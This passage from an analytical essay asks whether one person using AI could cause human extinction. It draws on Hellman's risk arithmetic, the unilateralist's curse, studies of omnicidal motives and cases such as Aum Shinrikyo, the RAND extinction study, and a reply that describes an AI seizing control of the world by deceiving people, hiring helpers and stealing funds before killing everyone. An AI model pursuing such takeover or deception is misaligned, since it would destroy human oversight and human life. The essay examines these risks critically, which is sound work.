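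Hellman, an engineer best known for co-inventing public-key cryptography, compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette in *Nuclear War*, written during the Cold War. Someone who plays every day with a six-chambered revolver will soon be dead. With 600 chambers they will last a hundred times longer on average, but they will still die if they keep playing. Hellman argued that every small war, false alarm and equipment failure was another pull of the trigger, and that over a century these small probabilities made nuclear war "virtually inevitable". He thought halving the number of warheads would only delay it, and that survival required giving up war and changing the thinking behind it.

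Hellman's comparison holds for a constant risk, but delay may be worth more than it suggests, because the danger might not last forever. If the annual rate of successful extinction attempts were 0.008 and the means were widely available for 20 years, the chance of extinction would be about 15 per cent. If the rate were a tenth of that, the chance would be under 2 per cent.

The rate could also fall, and if it falls fast enough, extinction never becomes nearly certain, even if the rate never reaches zero. When the rate changes over time, λt in the formula becomes the sum of the rates for all the years. A rate that starts at 0.1 and halves every year adds up to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. The chance that extinction ever happens is then 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. The same reasoning applies to nuclear war. *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022)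 reports that some campaigners against nuclear weapons have argued that halving the risk every year would still never bring it to zero, which is true but doesn't make war inevitable. The article also quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year, and each year's probability is 80 per cent of the previous year's, the total for all time is 5 per cent.

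Extinction is certain in the long run only if the yearly rates add up to infinity. This can happen even if the rate falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. For example, the sum is infinite if the rate is 0.1 in the first year, 0.1/2 in the second, 0.1/3 in the third and so on. Extinction would then be inevitable, but knowing that would not be useful, because the chance of extinction would take nearly 600 years to reach 50 per cent and more than 10^19 years, over a billion times the age of the universe, to reach 99 per cent.

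The rate could just as easily rise as fall, depending largely on whether defences improve faster than attacks. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", and no such war occurred. That doesn't prove the risk was small, but it shows that Snow had no grounds for certainty.

### When people don't act independently

The Strategist's main objection to the coin-toss argument is that one toss can change the odds of the next. It argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened people into being more careful.

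Something similar could happen with extinction attempts. In the invented example above, one attempt in 100 succeeds, so on average 99 would fail first. Some of those failures would probably kill many people. The survivors could respond by restricting access or increasing policing, but the formula assumes they would change nothing. If the first attempt succeeded, though, nobody would have any warning.

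Failed attempts could also prompt new ones. If each led to half an attempt on average, the original 80 a year would lead to 40 more, those would lead to another 20, and the total would approach 160, double the original rate. If each led to one or more, the total would keep growing until something interrupted it.

Shared causes are harder to see, and they can raise or lower the chance of extinction. Suppose all 80 attackers ask the same AI for a plan and get the same one. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 55 per cent. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the shared plan works, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. Another 80 people trying the same plan next year would not raise it. The average number of successes is 0.8 in both cases, but in the second they all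 come together, and any beyond the first make no difference.

Links between the factors, by contrast, raise the rate. In the invented example, a plan has a 1 in 10 chance of working and a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the authorities, which multiply to 1 in 100. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the failures of essential institutions may become correlated if those institutions depend on the same models and infrastructure. If the flaw that let an attack work also disabled the systems meant to catch it, the two chances could no longer be multiplied this way. The combined chance could be as high as 1 in 10, which would raise the annual rate from 0.8 to 8.

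The independence assumption can exaggerate the danger, because attackers who copy the same mistakes are less dangerous than an equal number of independent attackers. It can also understate the danger, because defences that share the same weakness protect less than an equal number of independent ones.

### Well-meaning people who go ahead

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who mean well. It considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each acts only if they think the action would do more good than harm. But their judgements contain random errors, so whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic member, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be.

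In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus an error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, meaning the action is harmful, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 50 per cent for four people and 97 per cent for twenty. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea for them to spread and destroy large areas of farmland.

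If an action were so bad that someone would have to be wrong by six standard deviations to approve of it, the model predicts that about eight of the world's eight billion people would still approve. At seven standard deviations, the expected number drops to 0.01. Real errors are unlikely to follow a bell curve that far out, so neither figure should be taken literally, but the comparison shows how much can depend on the few most extreme people in a large population.

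The possible remedies for the curse differ from those for deliberate extinction. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should talk to one another, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or consider what it means that nobody else has acted. The last can work without communication. A rational person who knows how many others could act will demand stronger evidence as that number grows, so p falls as N rises. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also criticises the common belief that the curse affects all agents, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that conformity would have stopped people like Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that the benefits of acting alone may look greater than they were because people remember the successes. The objection is also weaker for actions that nobody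 could undo.

None of these remedies would stop someone who wants to kill everyone out of hatred, because that person isn't trying to work out what is best for others. But some people might sincerely believe that human extinction would be good, for example because it would end suffering. Although they would be deliberate attackers, they would also fit the model of Bostrom and colleagues, since they would be acting on their own judgement of the common good. The fact that almost everyone else disagrees would give them a reason to doubt that judgement, if they were willing to consider it.

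## How many people would want everyone dead

The worked example in the previous section used an invented figure of one person in a million who wants everyone dead. The real proportion could be far higher or lower, but the argument that someone would use an extinction-capable AI requires only that it isn't zero.

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Torres (2016) imagines a world in which every citizen can reach a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it on purpose. Torres argues that anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would need two unusual traits. They would have to be suicidal, in the sense of not valuing their own survival, and "omnicidal", meaning that they wanted everyone else to die too. This excludes most violent people. A suicide bomber, for example, usually dies so that some group can live on. Torres's article *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the *Bulletin of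 the Atomic Scientists*, gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not achieve its goal of reclaiming Northern Ireland by killing everyone.

Torres sorts the possible culprits into five types. One is a superintelligent AI with goals of its own. Another is a rogue state, though Torres thinks states are unlikely to cause extinction on purpose because they want territory and power. The other three could be single actors: religious terrorists who think the world must end, ecoterrorists who think nature would be better off without people, and "idiosyncratic actors" with some private grievance or delusion. Torres suspects that this last type is the most common.

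A person could also cause extinction without having both traits. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual includes extortionists and people who are merely curious, and Torres mentions a doomsday cult that releases something by accident while preparing to act. But the claim that someone would use AI in order to cause extinction is mainly about people who want that result.

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later sorted dangerous people by their aims, which are largely independent of their motives. The table lists Torres's four aims alongside some real people and groups.

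| Aim | Example | Intended survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a large part of humanity | R.I.S.E., a group of students in 1970s Chicago | A few enlightened revolutionaries |
| Destroy civilization | Theodore Kaczynski | People living without modern technology |
| Provoke a final war | Aum Shinrikyo | Members of the cult and others with "great karma" |
| Cause extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front, going by its manifesto | Nobody |

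Only the last aim is extinction. The other three would all fail if nobody survived.

### Beliefs that could lead someone there

Kallenborn and Ackerman write that among eight billion people, some will suffer from severe depression, trauma or delusions, and others will have private belief systems that lead logically to Armageddon. They are almost sure that a few of these people will come to see wiping out the human race as a solution. This is a reasonable guess, but they infer it from the size of the population rather than from a count of such people. If only one person in a hundred billion wanted everyone dead, probably nobody alive today would.

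Unlike individuals, members of a group need a shared reason to want everyone dead. Kallenborn and Ackerman think only a few ideologies could provide one, and they describe the three they find most plausible.

They call the first *cathartic utopianism*, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. It occurs at the extremes of most major religions, in new religious movements and in some groups that await rescue by aliens. Many believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Others accept that all physical life will end but expect some immortal part of themselves to continue. Kallenborn and Ackerman think the only dangerous believers are those who think they must bring about the end themselves. Most are content to wait for it. Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and almost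 none of them have tried to make that happen sooner.

The second ideology is *extreme environmentalism*, which holds that humanity, or at least civilization, must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humans a "virus" and a "cancer". In 1989 an article in *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and spare every other species. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if it meant that "millions of people would die", which would still leave billions alive. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also wants humanity to end, but it rejects violence and coercion and hopes that people will stop having children.

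James Lee wanted people to stop having children too, but he was willing to use force. In 2010 he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded programmes that would discourage human births. Police shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone on Earth. If so, the people willing to end humanity may include some who would not kill everyone alive today.

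*Strong negative utilitarianism*, the third ideology, holds that only reducing suffering matters morally. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that it seems to recommend a "benevolent world-exploder", who would end all suffering by ending all life. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual who had explicitly adopted the theory. Efilism is a related doctrine that life involves so much suffering that it ought to end. In 2025, a man influenced by efilism used ordinary explosives to bomb a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California.

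Torres notes that negative utilitarians might become dangerous only once world-destroying technology was widely available. For them, an attack that killed half of humanity could be worse than no attack, since it would leave the other half in misery. They would want a weapon that was very likely to kill everyone. Their peaceful record so far is therefore weak evidence about what they would do with an AI that could cause extinction.

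### What past attackers wanted

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that combined apocalyptic beliefs with a serious weapons programme. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that an apocalypse was coming, that the cult had to start it, and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. Aum turned to violence after failing to win election to the Japanese parliament. Kallenborn and Ackerman's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes Aum's goal as a cataclysmic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Torres, Aum taught that people with great karma and those under the cult's protection would survive. Asahara wanted death on an enormous scale, but he was not aiming for extinction, because he wanted followers afterwards.

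Aum had some trained scientists and pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine for causing earthquakes. Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for the cult but, according to Amodei, lacked the expertise and resources to succeed in 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) stresses that the cult failed to produce a biological weapon capable of mass casualties even though it was rich and highly motivated.

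Its chemists did better, and on 20 March 1995 members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people (14 in later counts) and injuring thousands. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes how the cult developed its weapons, drawing on accounts from insiders. Some of these insiders were in prison or on death row, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on weapons of mass destruction. Fox News, reporting on the study, called the cult's efforts "often bumbling" but said persistence was key to its success with sarin. Aum's members kept going through repeated failures, so we can't assume that every group with apocalyptic aims will give up when its early attempts fail.

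R.I.S.E. was a much smaller group of college students in Chicago. In 1972 they planned to spread diseases that would kill most of humanity, after which a select few would start again in harmony with nature. They later narrowed the plan to killing the people in five states around Chicago, and never carried it out. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a group hoping to repopulate the Earth would avoid any method that left it uninhabitable.

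Kaczynski wanted industrial society to collapse. Torres describes this objective as "neither suicide nor omnicide", and thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that ended civilization. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax attacker, had rare expertise, but nothing about the attacks suggests that he wanted to end humanity. The attacker mailed anthrax to particular targets, and it doesn't spread from person to person.

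Eric Harris, a teenager who wrote in his journal about wanting to kill mankind, expressed the clearest wish for extinction in these cases. In 1999 he and Dylan Klebold murdered 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado, and then killed themselves. Torres thinks it plausible that the pair would have pressed a doomsday button. Nobody can know that, but Harris's journal is better evidence than anything Aum did that some people want everyone dead. The attack also fits Amodei's suspicion that such people are often bad at carrying out complicated plans. The two had built large propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria but failed to explode.

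A group's aim can be hard to judge from outside. In *Agential Risks*, Torres lists Islamic State among movements that have advocated something like omnicide, because it expected a final battle in Syria followed by divine judgment. In the *Bulletin* article, published the same year, Torres argues that weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's vision of Muslim control over the Middle East. Both descriptions have some basis in what the group said, but only the first implies that its members might use AI to cause human extinction.

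People who want survivors could still kill everyone by mistake if their weapon were powerful enough. Torres suggests studying which people would choose which tools, since someone like Kaczynski would have reason to avoid a weapon that left nobody alive. A capable AI might make such mistakes less common by warning a user like Asahara that his plan would kill his followers too, but only if he believed the warning.

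### What surveys can measure

Researchers have surveyed a milder attitude called "need for chaos", which they define as a desire to begin anew by destroying established structures. According to Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, some 5,000 Americans rated their agreement with a list of statements for a 2021 paper, and the researchers concluded that about 15 per cent of the US population leans towards chaos.

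*A need for chaos powers some Americans' support for Elon Musk* (Young and Arceneaux, 2025) describes a later survey of 1,600 Americans that included a statement fairly close to the subject of extinction. The statement was that the respondent fantasizes about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Fewer than 20 per cent agreed with this or any of the other statements, including "I think society should be burned to the ground". In a separate poll of 1,000 people, Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea that American society should be* (2025) found that 14 per cent agreed that American society should be burned to the ground, and 4 per cent agreed strongly.

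If that 4 per cent meant it literally, about 10 million American adults would strongly favour burning down their own society. Almost none of them try to. Some may have been expressing anger, and others may have wanted drastic but peaceful reform. PsyPost (2022) quotes researchers from an international study as saying that a considerable fraction of people with a high need for chaos do not want "destruction for the sake of destruction" and imagine rebuilding institutions without violence. Even the statement about wanting a natural disaster describes a fantasy in which the disaster, not a person, does the killing, and some people survive.

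These surveys suggest that the number of people with destructive wishes can change. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* describes the need for chaos as a mindset, rather than a stable trait, that people with certain personalities develop in certain circumstances, such as social rejection or a threat to their status. An economic crisis or rising unemployment might therefore increase the number, though nobody has shown that this applies to the far rarer wish for human extinction.

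Ordinary surveys are too small to measure so rare a wish, however well the question is worded. If one person in a million wanted everyone dead, a survey of 1,600 people would include an average of 0.0016 such people. If 4 per cent of respondents were joking or had misread the question, they would produce 64 false positives. Pollsters would have to question about three million people to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one person who wanted everyone dead, and that person might well lie.

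Poll answers can also be mistaken for a wish to kill people. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked American adults to imagine that everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives, but otherwise only those who pressed red survive. Blue was chosen by 64 per cent and red by 19 per cent. Pressing red guarantees your own survival, and nobody would die if everyone pressed it, so choosing red is not a vote to kill anyone. The poll measures how far people trust one another, not how many want humanity to end. When YouGov asked other respondents the same question with purple in place of red, 24 per cent chose the safe button. The difference could be chance, but it is thousands of times larger than one in a million, so a poll like this could not detect a group that small.

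Crime statistics also don't show how many people would want everyone dead. Murder-suicides show that some people are willing to kill and die, but most of them choose specific victims, often their own family, and show no interest in killing everyone else.

No good estimate exists of how many people would destroy humanity if they could. The available evidence suggests that at least a few people want to, but it doesn't show whether there are ten of them or a hundred thousand.

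### Buttons that do something

LessWrong, a web forum whose members often discuss rationality and the risks of AI, has several times given selected users a button that could take down its front page for a day. Each experiment marks the anniversary of the day in 1983 when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

In 2019 about 125 trusted users received codes that could take down LessWrong's front page, and none of them used one. *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button, some probably by accident, and that 18 went on to enter codes, all of them wrong. Several did so before finding out what the button was for. The next year the organisers sent out about 275 codes, and one user took the front page down after someone posing as an administrator told him he needed to enter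 his code to keep the site up. In 2021, according to *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021), 200 people had codes that could take down either LessWrong or a related forum, and both sites stayed up.

In 2022 the organisers made the button anonymous and lowered the reputation users needed to press it as the day went on. The front page went down in less than three hours because a bug let accounts with no reputation press the button. The organisers restored the page, but it went down again when about 1,500 users were able to press the button. In 2024 they ran a role-playing game in which ten "generals" could each launch a pretend nuclear strike. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold, 2024) reports that nobody launched one, although the incentives favoured doing so.

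The site stayed up when a few trusted people had access and went down when many strangers did, but this is weak evidence about extinction because the worst possible outcome was a day without a web page. One user commented in 2019 that they would rarely even notice. People who would take down the page as a joke might be appalled by the thought of hurting anyone, so the failures don't show that anyone would press a deadly button. Another commenter worried that the successful years would create a false sense of security, because people who can resist one kind of button may not resist another.

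The experiments are more informative about curiosity, carelessness and deception. People pressed a button without knowing what it did, and a well-meaning person pressed it because someone had lied to him, all without having to want destruction. These problems would matter more for extinction if AI made causing it nearly as easy as pressing a button.

### Whether they would go through with it

Someone who wants everyone dead may never act on it. The objection that Amodei calls the best is that many violent people might avoid a biological attack because it risks infecting them, makes it hard to choose victims, lacks drama and takes months of work.

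Someone who wants to kill everyone has no need to choose victims, and if they also want to die, they have no reason to fear infection. These two drawbacks therefore count more against Amodei's prediction of attacks that kill millions than against the claim about extinction. The lack of drama and the need for patience would still be drawbacks.

The history of murder gives some support to the idea that taste affects which methods killers choose. Amodei observes that serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings later became more common while serial killing declined. No change in technology explains this. Killers seem to copy one another, so methods go in and out of fashion. So violent people don't automatically adopt the deadliest method they can find, but their preferences could change quickly. A single famous attack planned with AI might start a new fashion,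 even if it failed. Amodei notes that people have already used AI chatbots in attacks, though not in biological attacks.

He acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict his view that the people most able to cause mass death are the least likely to want it. But he argues that only able people can succeed at difficult attacks, so successful attackers will be able even if most people with the motive are not. Crimes that take little ability, such as school shootings, attract a different sort of person. He predicts that if AI removed the need for skill, many people who have the motive but lack the skill would start attempting larger attacks.

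Amodei's main answer to the objection is that even if the motive is extremely rare, one person with it is enough. To cause extinction, though, that person must also be persistent enough to act on it. Suppose again that 8,000 people want everyone dead. If one in 10,000 of them would see a long project through, there is about a 55 per cent chance that at least one such person exists. If only one in a million would, the chance is less than 1 per cent. The need for persistence could therefore be a real protection if persistence is rare enough among these people. Nobody has measured how rare it is either, and Kaczynski's 17 years of bombings show that a disturbed loner can be very persistent.

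AI could weaken this protection, depending on how it helps. With an AI adviser, the user still has to do the work, and many people would give up, run out of money or feel better before they finished. With an AI agent, the user might only have to type a request and wait, so people who want everyone dead for a single evening would count as well as those who want it for months. A brief wish is almost certainly more common than a lasting one, though nobody knows by how much. If the agent needed several weeks to carry out the plan, some users would have time to regret the request and cancel it, as long as the agent still took orders.

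### Why the record so far says little

Humanity's survival so far is no evidence about how many people want everyone dead, because nobody who wanted it has had the means. Extinction would not have happened whether ten people wanted it or ten million. Even if someone had had the means, a successful attempt would have left nobody to record it.

People who had the means and chose not to use them would be better evidence, but there have been very few. The nearest group may be the people able to create new pathogens, who number 30,000 by an estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. As far as anyone knows, none of them has deliberately started a pandemic. If they have all had this ability for ten years, that is 300,000 person-years without an attack. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate is then unlikely to be above about one attack per 100,000 person-years. At that rate, eight billion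 people with the same ability would carry out 80,000 attacks a year. The true rate could also be zero, but the 30,000 are mostly trained scientists with careers to lose, so the rate among everyone else might be even higher than this limit.

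## The case that one person could not do it, even with AI

However many people want everyone dead, none can succeed without a plan that would work. The invented example earlier assumed that one serious attempt in ten had such a plan. Some researchers think the real figure for a single person is close to zero, perhaps exactly zero, because killing every human is much harder than killing most of them.

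The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, in May 2025. Vermeer explained the work to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", then tried to disprove this. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

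The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario that would probably, but not certainly, kill everyone would not disprove it. The team's findings about each scenario are therefore more useful than its conclusion about the hypothesis.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

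The RAND researchers were less sure about disease. They couldn't determine whether engineered pathogens present a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes their report at length. Vermeer writes that engineering could probably bring lethality close to 100 per cent. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too.

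The third scenario was geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate. The team concluded that speeding up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

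RAND's study doesn't show that extinction is impossible, but the one method RAND considered clearly sufficient would require a huge chemical industry working in secret, which is far beyond the scale of a lone attacker.

### Why killing almost everyone is not enough

Vermeer points out in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The table applies the same calculation to other death rates, assuming a population of eight billion.

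| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill more than 99.99995 per cent of humanity. The last few thousand would be the hardest to kill, because they would include people on remote islands, people who hid early and people with rare resistance. An attacker who had killed the first 99 per cent could not expect the same method to work on the rest.

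Nielsen cites a strain of the myxoma virus that kills nearly every European rabbit it infects as evidence that viruses can be that deadly. In 1950, Australia released another very deadly strain to control its European rabbits. It killed an enormous number of them, and Australians have kept trying to get rid of the rest by other means, but the country still has plenty of rabbits. The comparison with humans is imperfect. Humans breed much more slowly than rabbits and depend on one another for food, medicine and power, so they might not recover as well. But they can also learn about an outbreak and move somewhere isolated, such as an island.

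The number of survivors may matter less than where they are. If 800,000 people survived at random, or one person in 10,000, a city of ten million would have about a thousand survivors, but a typical village would have none. People would have to find one another while the systems that had kept them alive were failing. Five thousand people in one isolated community might have better prospects. The Sociable quotes RAND's warning that the risk of extinction could still be high even if a viable population survived, because that population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. The report also notes that a capable attacker might combine several methods, in which case no single method would have to reach everybody.

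### An AI's task and a person's task

RAND studied an AI acting on its own aims, whereas the claim is about a person who uses AI. Weapons have the same limits in both cases, because a warhead destroys the same area whoever launches it. But the report also lists four things an AI would need, and concludes that it would fail if it lacked any one of them. These requirements change when a human is in charge.

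| What RAND says an AI would need | If a person directs the AI |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | The person supplies it |
| Control over key physical systems | Still necessary, and an AI adviser has none |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Still necessary, though the person can hire helpers and buy things |
| The ability to carry on without human maintainers | Still necessary if survivors have to be hunted down |

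The first requirement, intent, is the easiest for a human to meet. RAND found that extinction would not be plausible in any of its scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it, and the claim assumes that such people exist. A person who wants to cause extinction is therefore more dangerous than an AI that has no wish to harm anyone.

The fourth is probably the hardest. Killing most people would also kill those who run power stations and data centres, and according to the report, the infrastructure AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down". An attacker who had relied on an AI adviser would lose it just when they had to find the remaining survivors, and if the attacker had died in the attack, nobody would be searching for them.

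In a 2023 *Noema* article, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues centre their case against extinction by a rogue AI on its dependence on people. To do without people, an AI would need automated mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres, and the supply chains that connect them. They argue that a superintelligence would understand this and try to preserve humanity. Their argument doesn't apply to a human attacker, because an obedient AI could help destroy the people who maintain it if its user didn't care what happened afterwards, though it would still lack the means to kill everyone who was left.

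This protection would disappear if machines could run the economy without people. Richards and colleagues expected that to take a long time, partly because robotics was advancing more slowly than AI, and they thought people would have many chances to intervene before it happened. The protection also wouldn't help against a method that kept working without an operator, such as a gas that stayed in the atmosphere for centuries.

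RAND also considered one attacker at a time, but if AI were widely available, there could be hundreds. People who escaped one attack might die in another, even if the attackers did not know of one another. But the attacks would have to come close together, because once a large attack brought down power and communications, most of the other would-be attackers would lose their AI too.

### Three ways terrorists could do it

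Kallenborn and Ackerman come closer to the claim because they consider human attackers. They describe three ways terrorists could cause existential harm, a term they use to include harm short of extinction.

The first is an *existential attack*, meant to destroy humanity or to set off events that would. They think terrorists could never plausibly get enough nuclear weapons of their own and would have to exploit governments' weapons. Terrorists could break into the systems that control the weapons, then launch the weapons or fake signs of an incoming attack. These systems are among the best protected in the world, though many people believe they are still vulnerable. Terrorists could also try to trick political and military leaders into starting a nuclear war, but this would depend on how those leaders reacted during a crisis, which no attacker could reliably predict. If RAND is right about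 nuclear war, some people would survive even if the attackers succeeded in starting one.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that could plausibly let terrorists threaten humanity on their own, because living organisms multiply and can spread by themselves. But natural limits on disease and people's ability to respond to outbreaks "set a high bar" for anything that would kill everyone. One natural limit is that deadlier diseases have tended to spread less well. Kallenborn and Ackerman think traditional microbiology is unlikely to overcome these obstacles, but modern biotechnology might.

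Experts disagree about this. Some consider the threat overblown and cite persistent technical obstacles, and scientists still understand little about how groups of genes work together. Others think we are almost certain to face at least one such threat as the techniques spread. The US National Academies acknowledged in a study that scientists could eventually overcome most, if not all, of the bottlenecks in creating and modifying pathogens. But extinction would take more than the ability to design pathogens freely, because the isolated communities in RAND's scenario would still be there.

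The second pathway is an *existential spoiler*, which means sabotaging something that protects humanity. For example, a terrorist working inside a space agency could wreck its mission to deflect a large asteroid, which would then hit Earth and kill everyone. This might take very little skill, and AI could help the saboteur get the right job, but the plan only works if such an asteroid is already heading for Earth, which AI couldn't bring about. In 2022 astronomers found an asteroid between 1.1 and 2.3 kilometres across that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe as large enough to destroy humanity, but the astronomers don't expect it to cross Earth's orbit for centuries.

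The third pathway is *systemic harm*, in which an attack leaves the world less able to deal with some other danger. For example, governments might respond to a biological attack by banning research they later need to stop a natural pandemic. Kallenborn and Ackerman define this pathway as unintentional, so it falls outside the claim, even if the attacker had used AI.

They find that the easier an attack is to carry out, the more its success depends on circumstances outside the attacker's control. They judge the likelihood that terrorism will cause existential harm to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", though they think it theoretically possible. An attack on all humanity would take expertise and resources far beyond those of even a state-sponsored group. This is strong evidence that nobody could have done it in 2023, when they published the article, but weaker evidence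 about a future in which everyone has very capable AI, because they name AI as one of the advances that might lower the barriers considerably.

### Taking control first

The month after RAND's report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on such dangers, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. One of its objections is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate. The Observatory thinks the RAND team was trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves.

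A commenter on the reply wrote that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have named a method RAND had missed. The Observatory had argued that the attacker would not need to kill everyone at once, but it had not named a new weapon.

People who seize power by force rarely kill all their new subjects. The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or about one in 8,000. The country then surrendered. An AI that had taken control of the world in a similar way could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". According to another comment on the reply, it would have billions of years.

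If this is right, being spread across the planet would protect people much less than RAND supposes. People could wait out a two-year pandemic on a remote island, but they would struggle to hide there from a government that could search every island for a century. RAND's point about maintainers would also no longer apply, because people would keep running the power stations until the AI could replace them.

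Rotterdam is a less convincing precedent for how easily the world would surrender. The Dutch faced a large army, and most could expect to live if they gave in. People who knew their attacker planned to kill them would have little reason to stop fighting, so the attacker would have to hide the plan. The Observatory does expect an AI to manipulate people's beliefs, and to hire people for any work it couldn't do itself, perhaps with money stolen from banks.

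A human attacker would also have much less time than an AI. Someone who gained control of the world at 40 might have 40 years to carry out the plan, and would have to stay in power, keep wanting everyone dead and keep the plan secret throughout. To take longer, they would have to leave the task to an AI that would continue after their death, which would make it the deliberately hostile AI that Bengio describes. The Observatory's argument therefore mainly supports the claim that someone could cause extinction by building or releasing a hostile AI. It is much weaker support for the claim that someone could do so with an AI that only gave advice.

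The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. The Observatory calls RAND's conclusion "vastly overconfident", but agrees that its own scenario is speculative and that calculations can't settle whether it is plausible. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone. When Anthropic researchers warned about extinction in September 2026, Axios reported that they acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of it within a decade, which RAND's findings don't contradict.

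### Methods nobody has discovered

RAND could examine only methods that people already know about. Nielsen is concerned about recipes for ruin that nobody has found yet, and he argues that experts have often failed to foresee what nature makes possible. One of his examples is Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to President Truman, who said the atomic bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy knew the navy's weapons well and had taught physics and chemistry, but the bomb relied on a process unlike anything in his experience.

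Specialists in the right field can be wrong too. Nielsen gives the example of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a material they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

These examples show that new weapons can be much more powerful than experts expect. But neither weapon could kill everyone, and both took the resources of a superpower. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and correctly concluded that it could not. Scientists can rule out a recipe for ruin by calculation, but only after someone has thought of it.

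Nielsen offers *mirror bacteria* as a plausible candidate. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but life on Earth generally uses only one. Mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical, would be made of the opposite forms. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, and that they would spread unchecked and drive many species extinct. Researchers had been working on some basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity, but many of them helped publish a warning in the journal *Science* and gave up the work.

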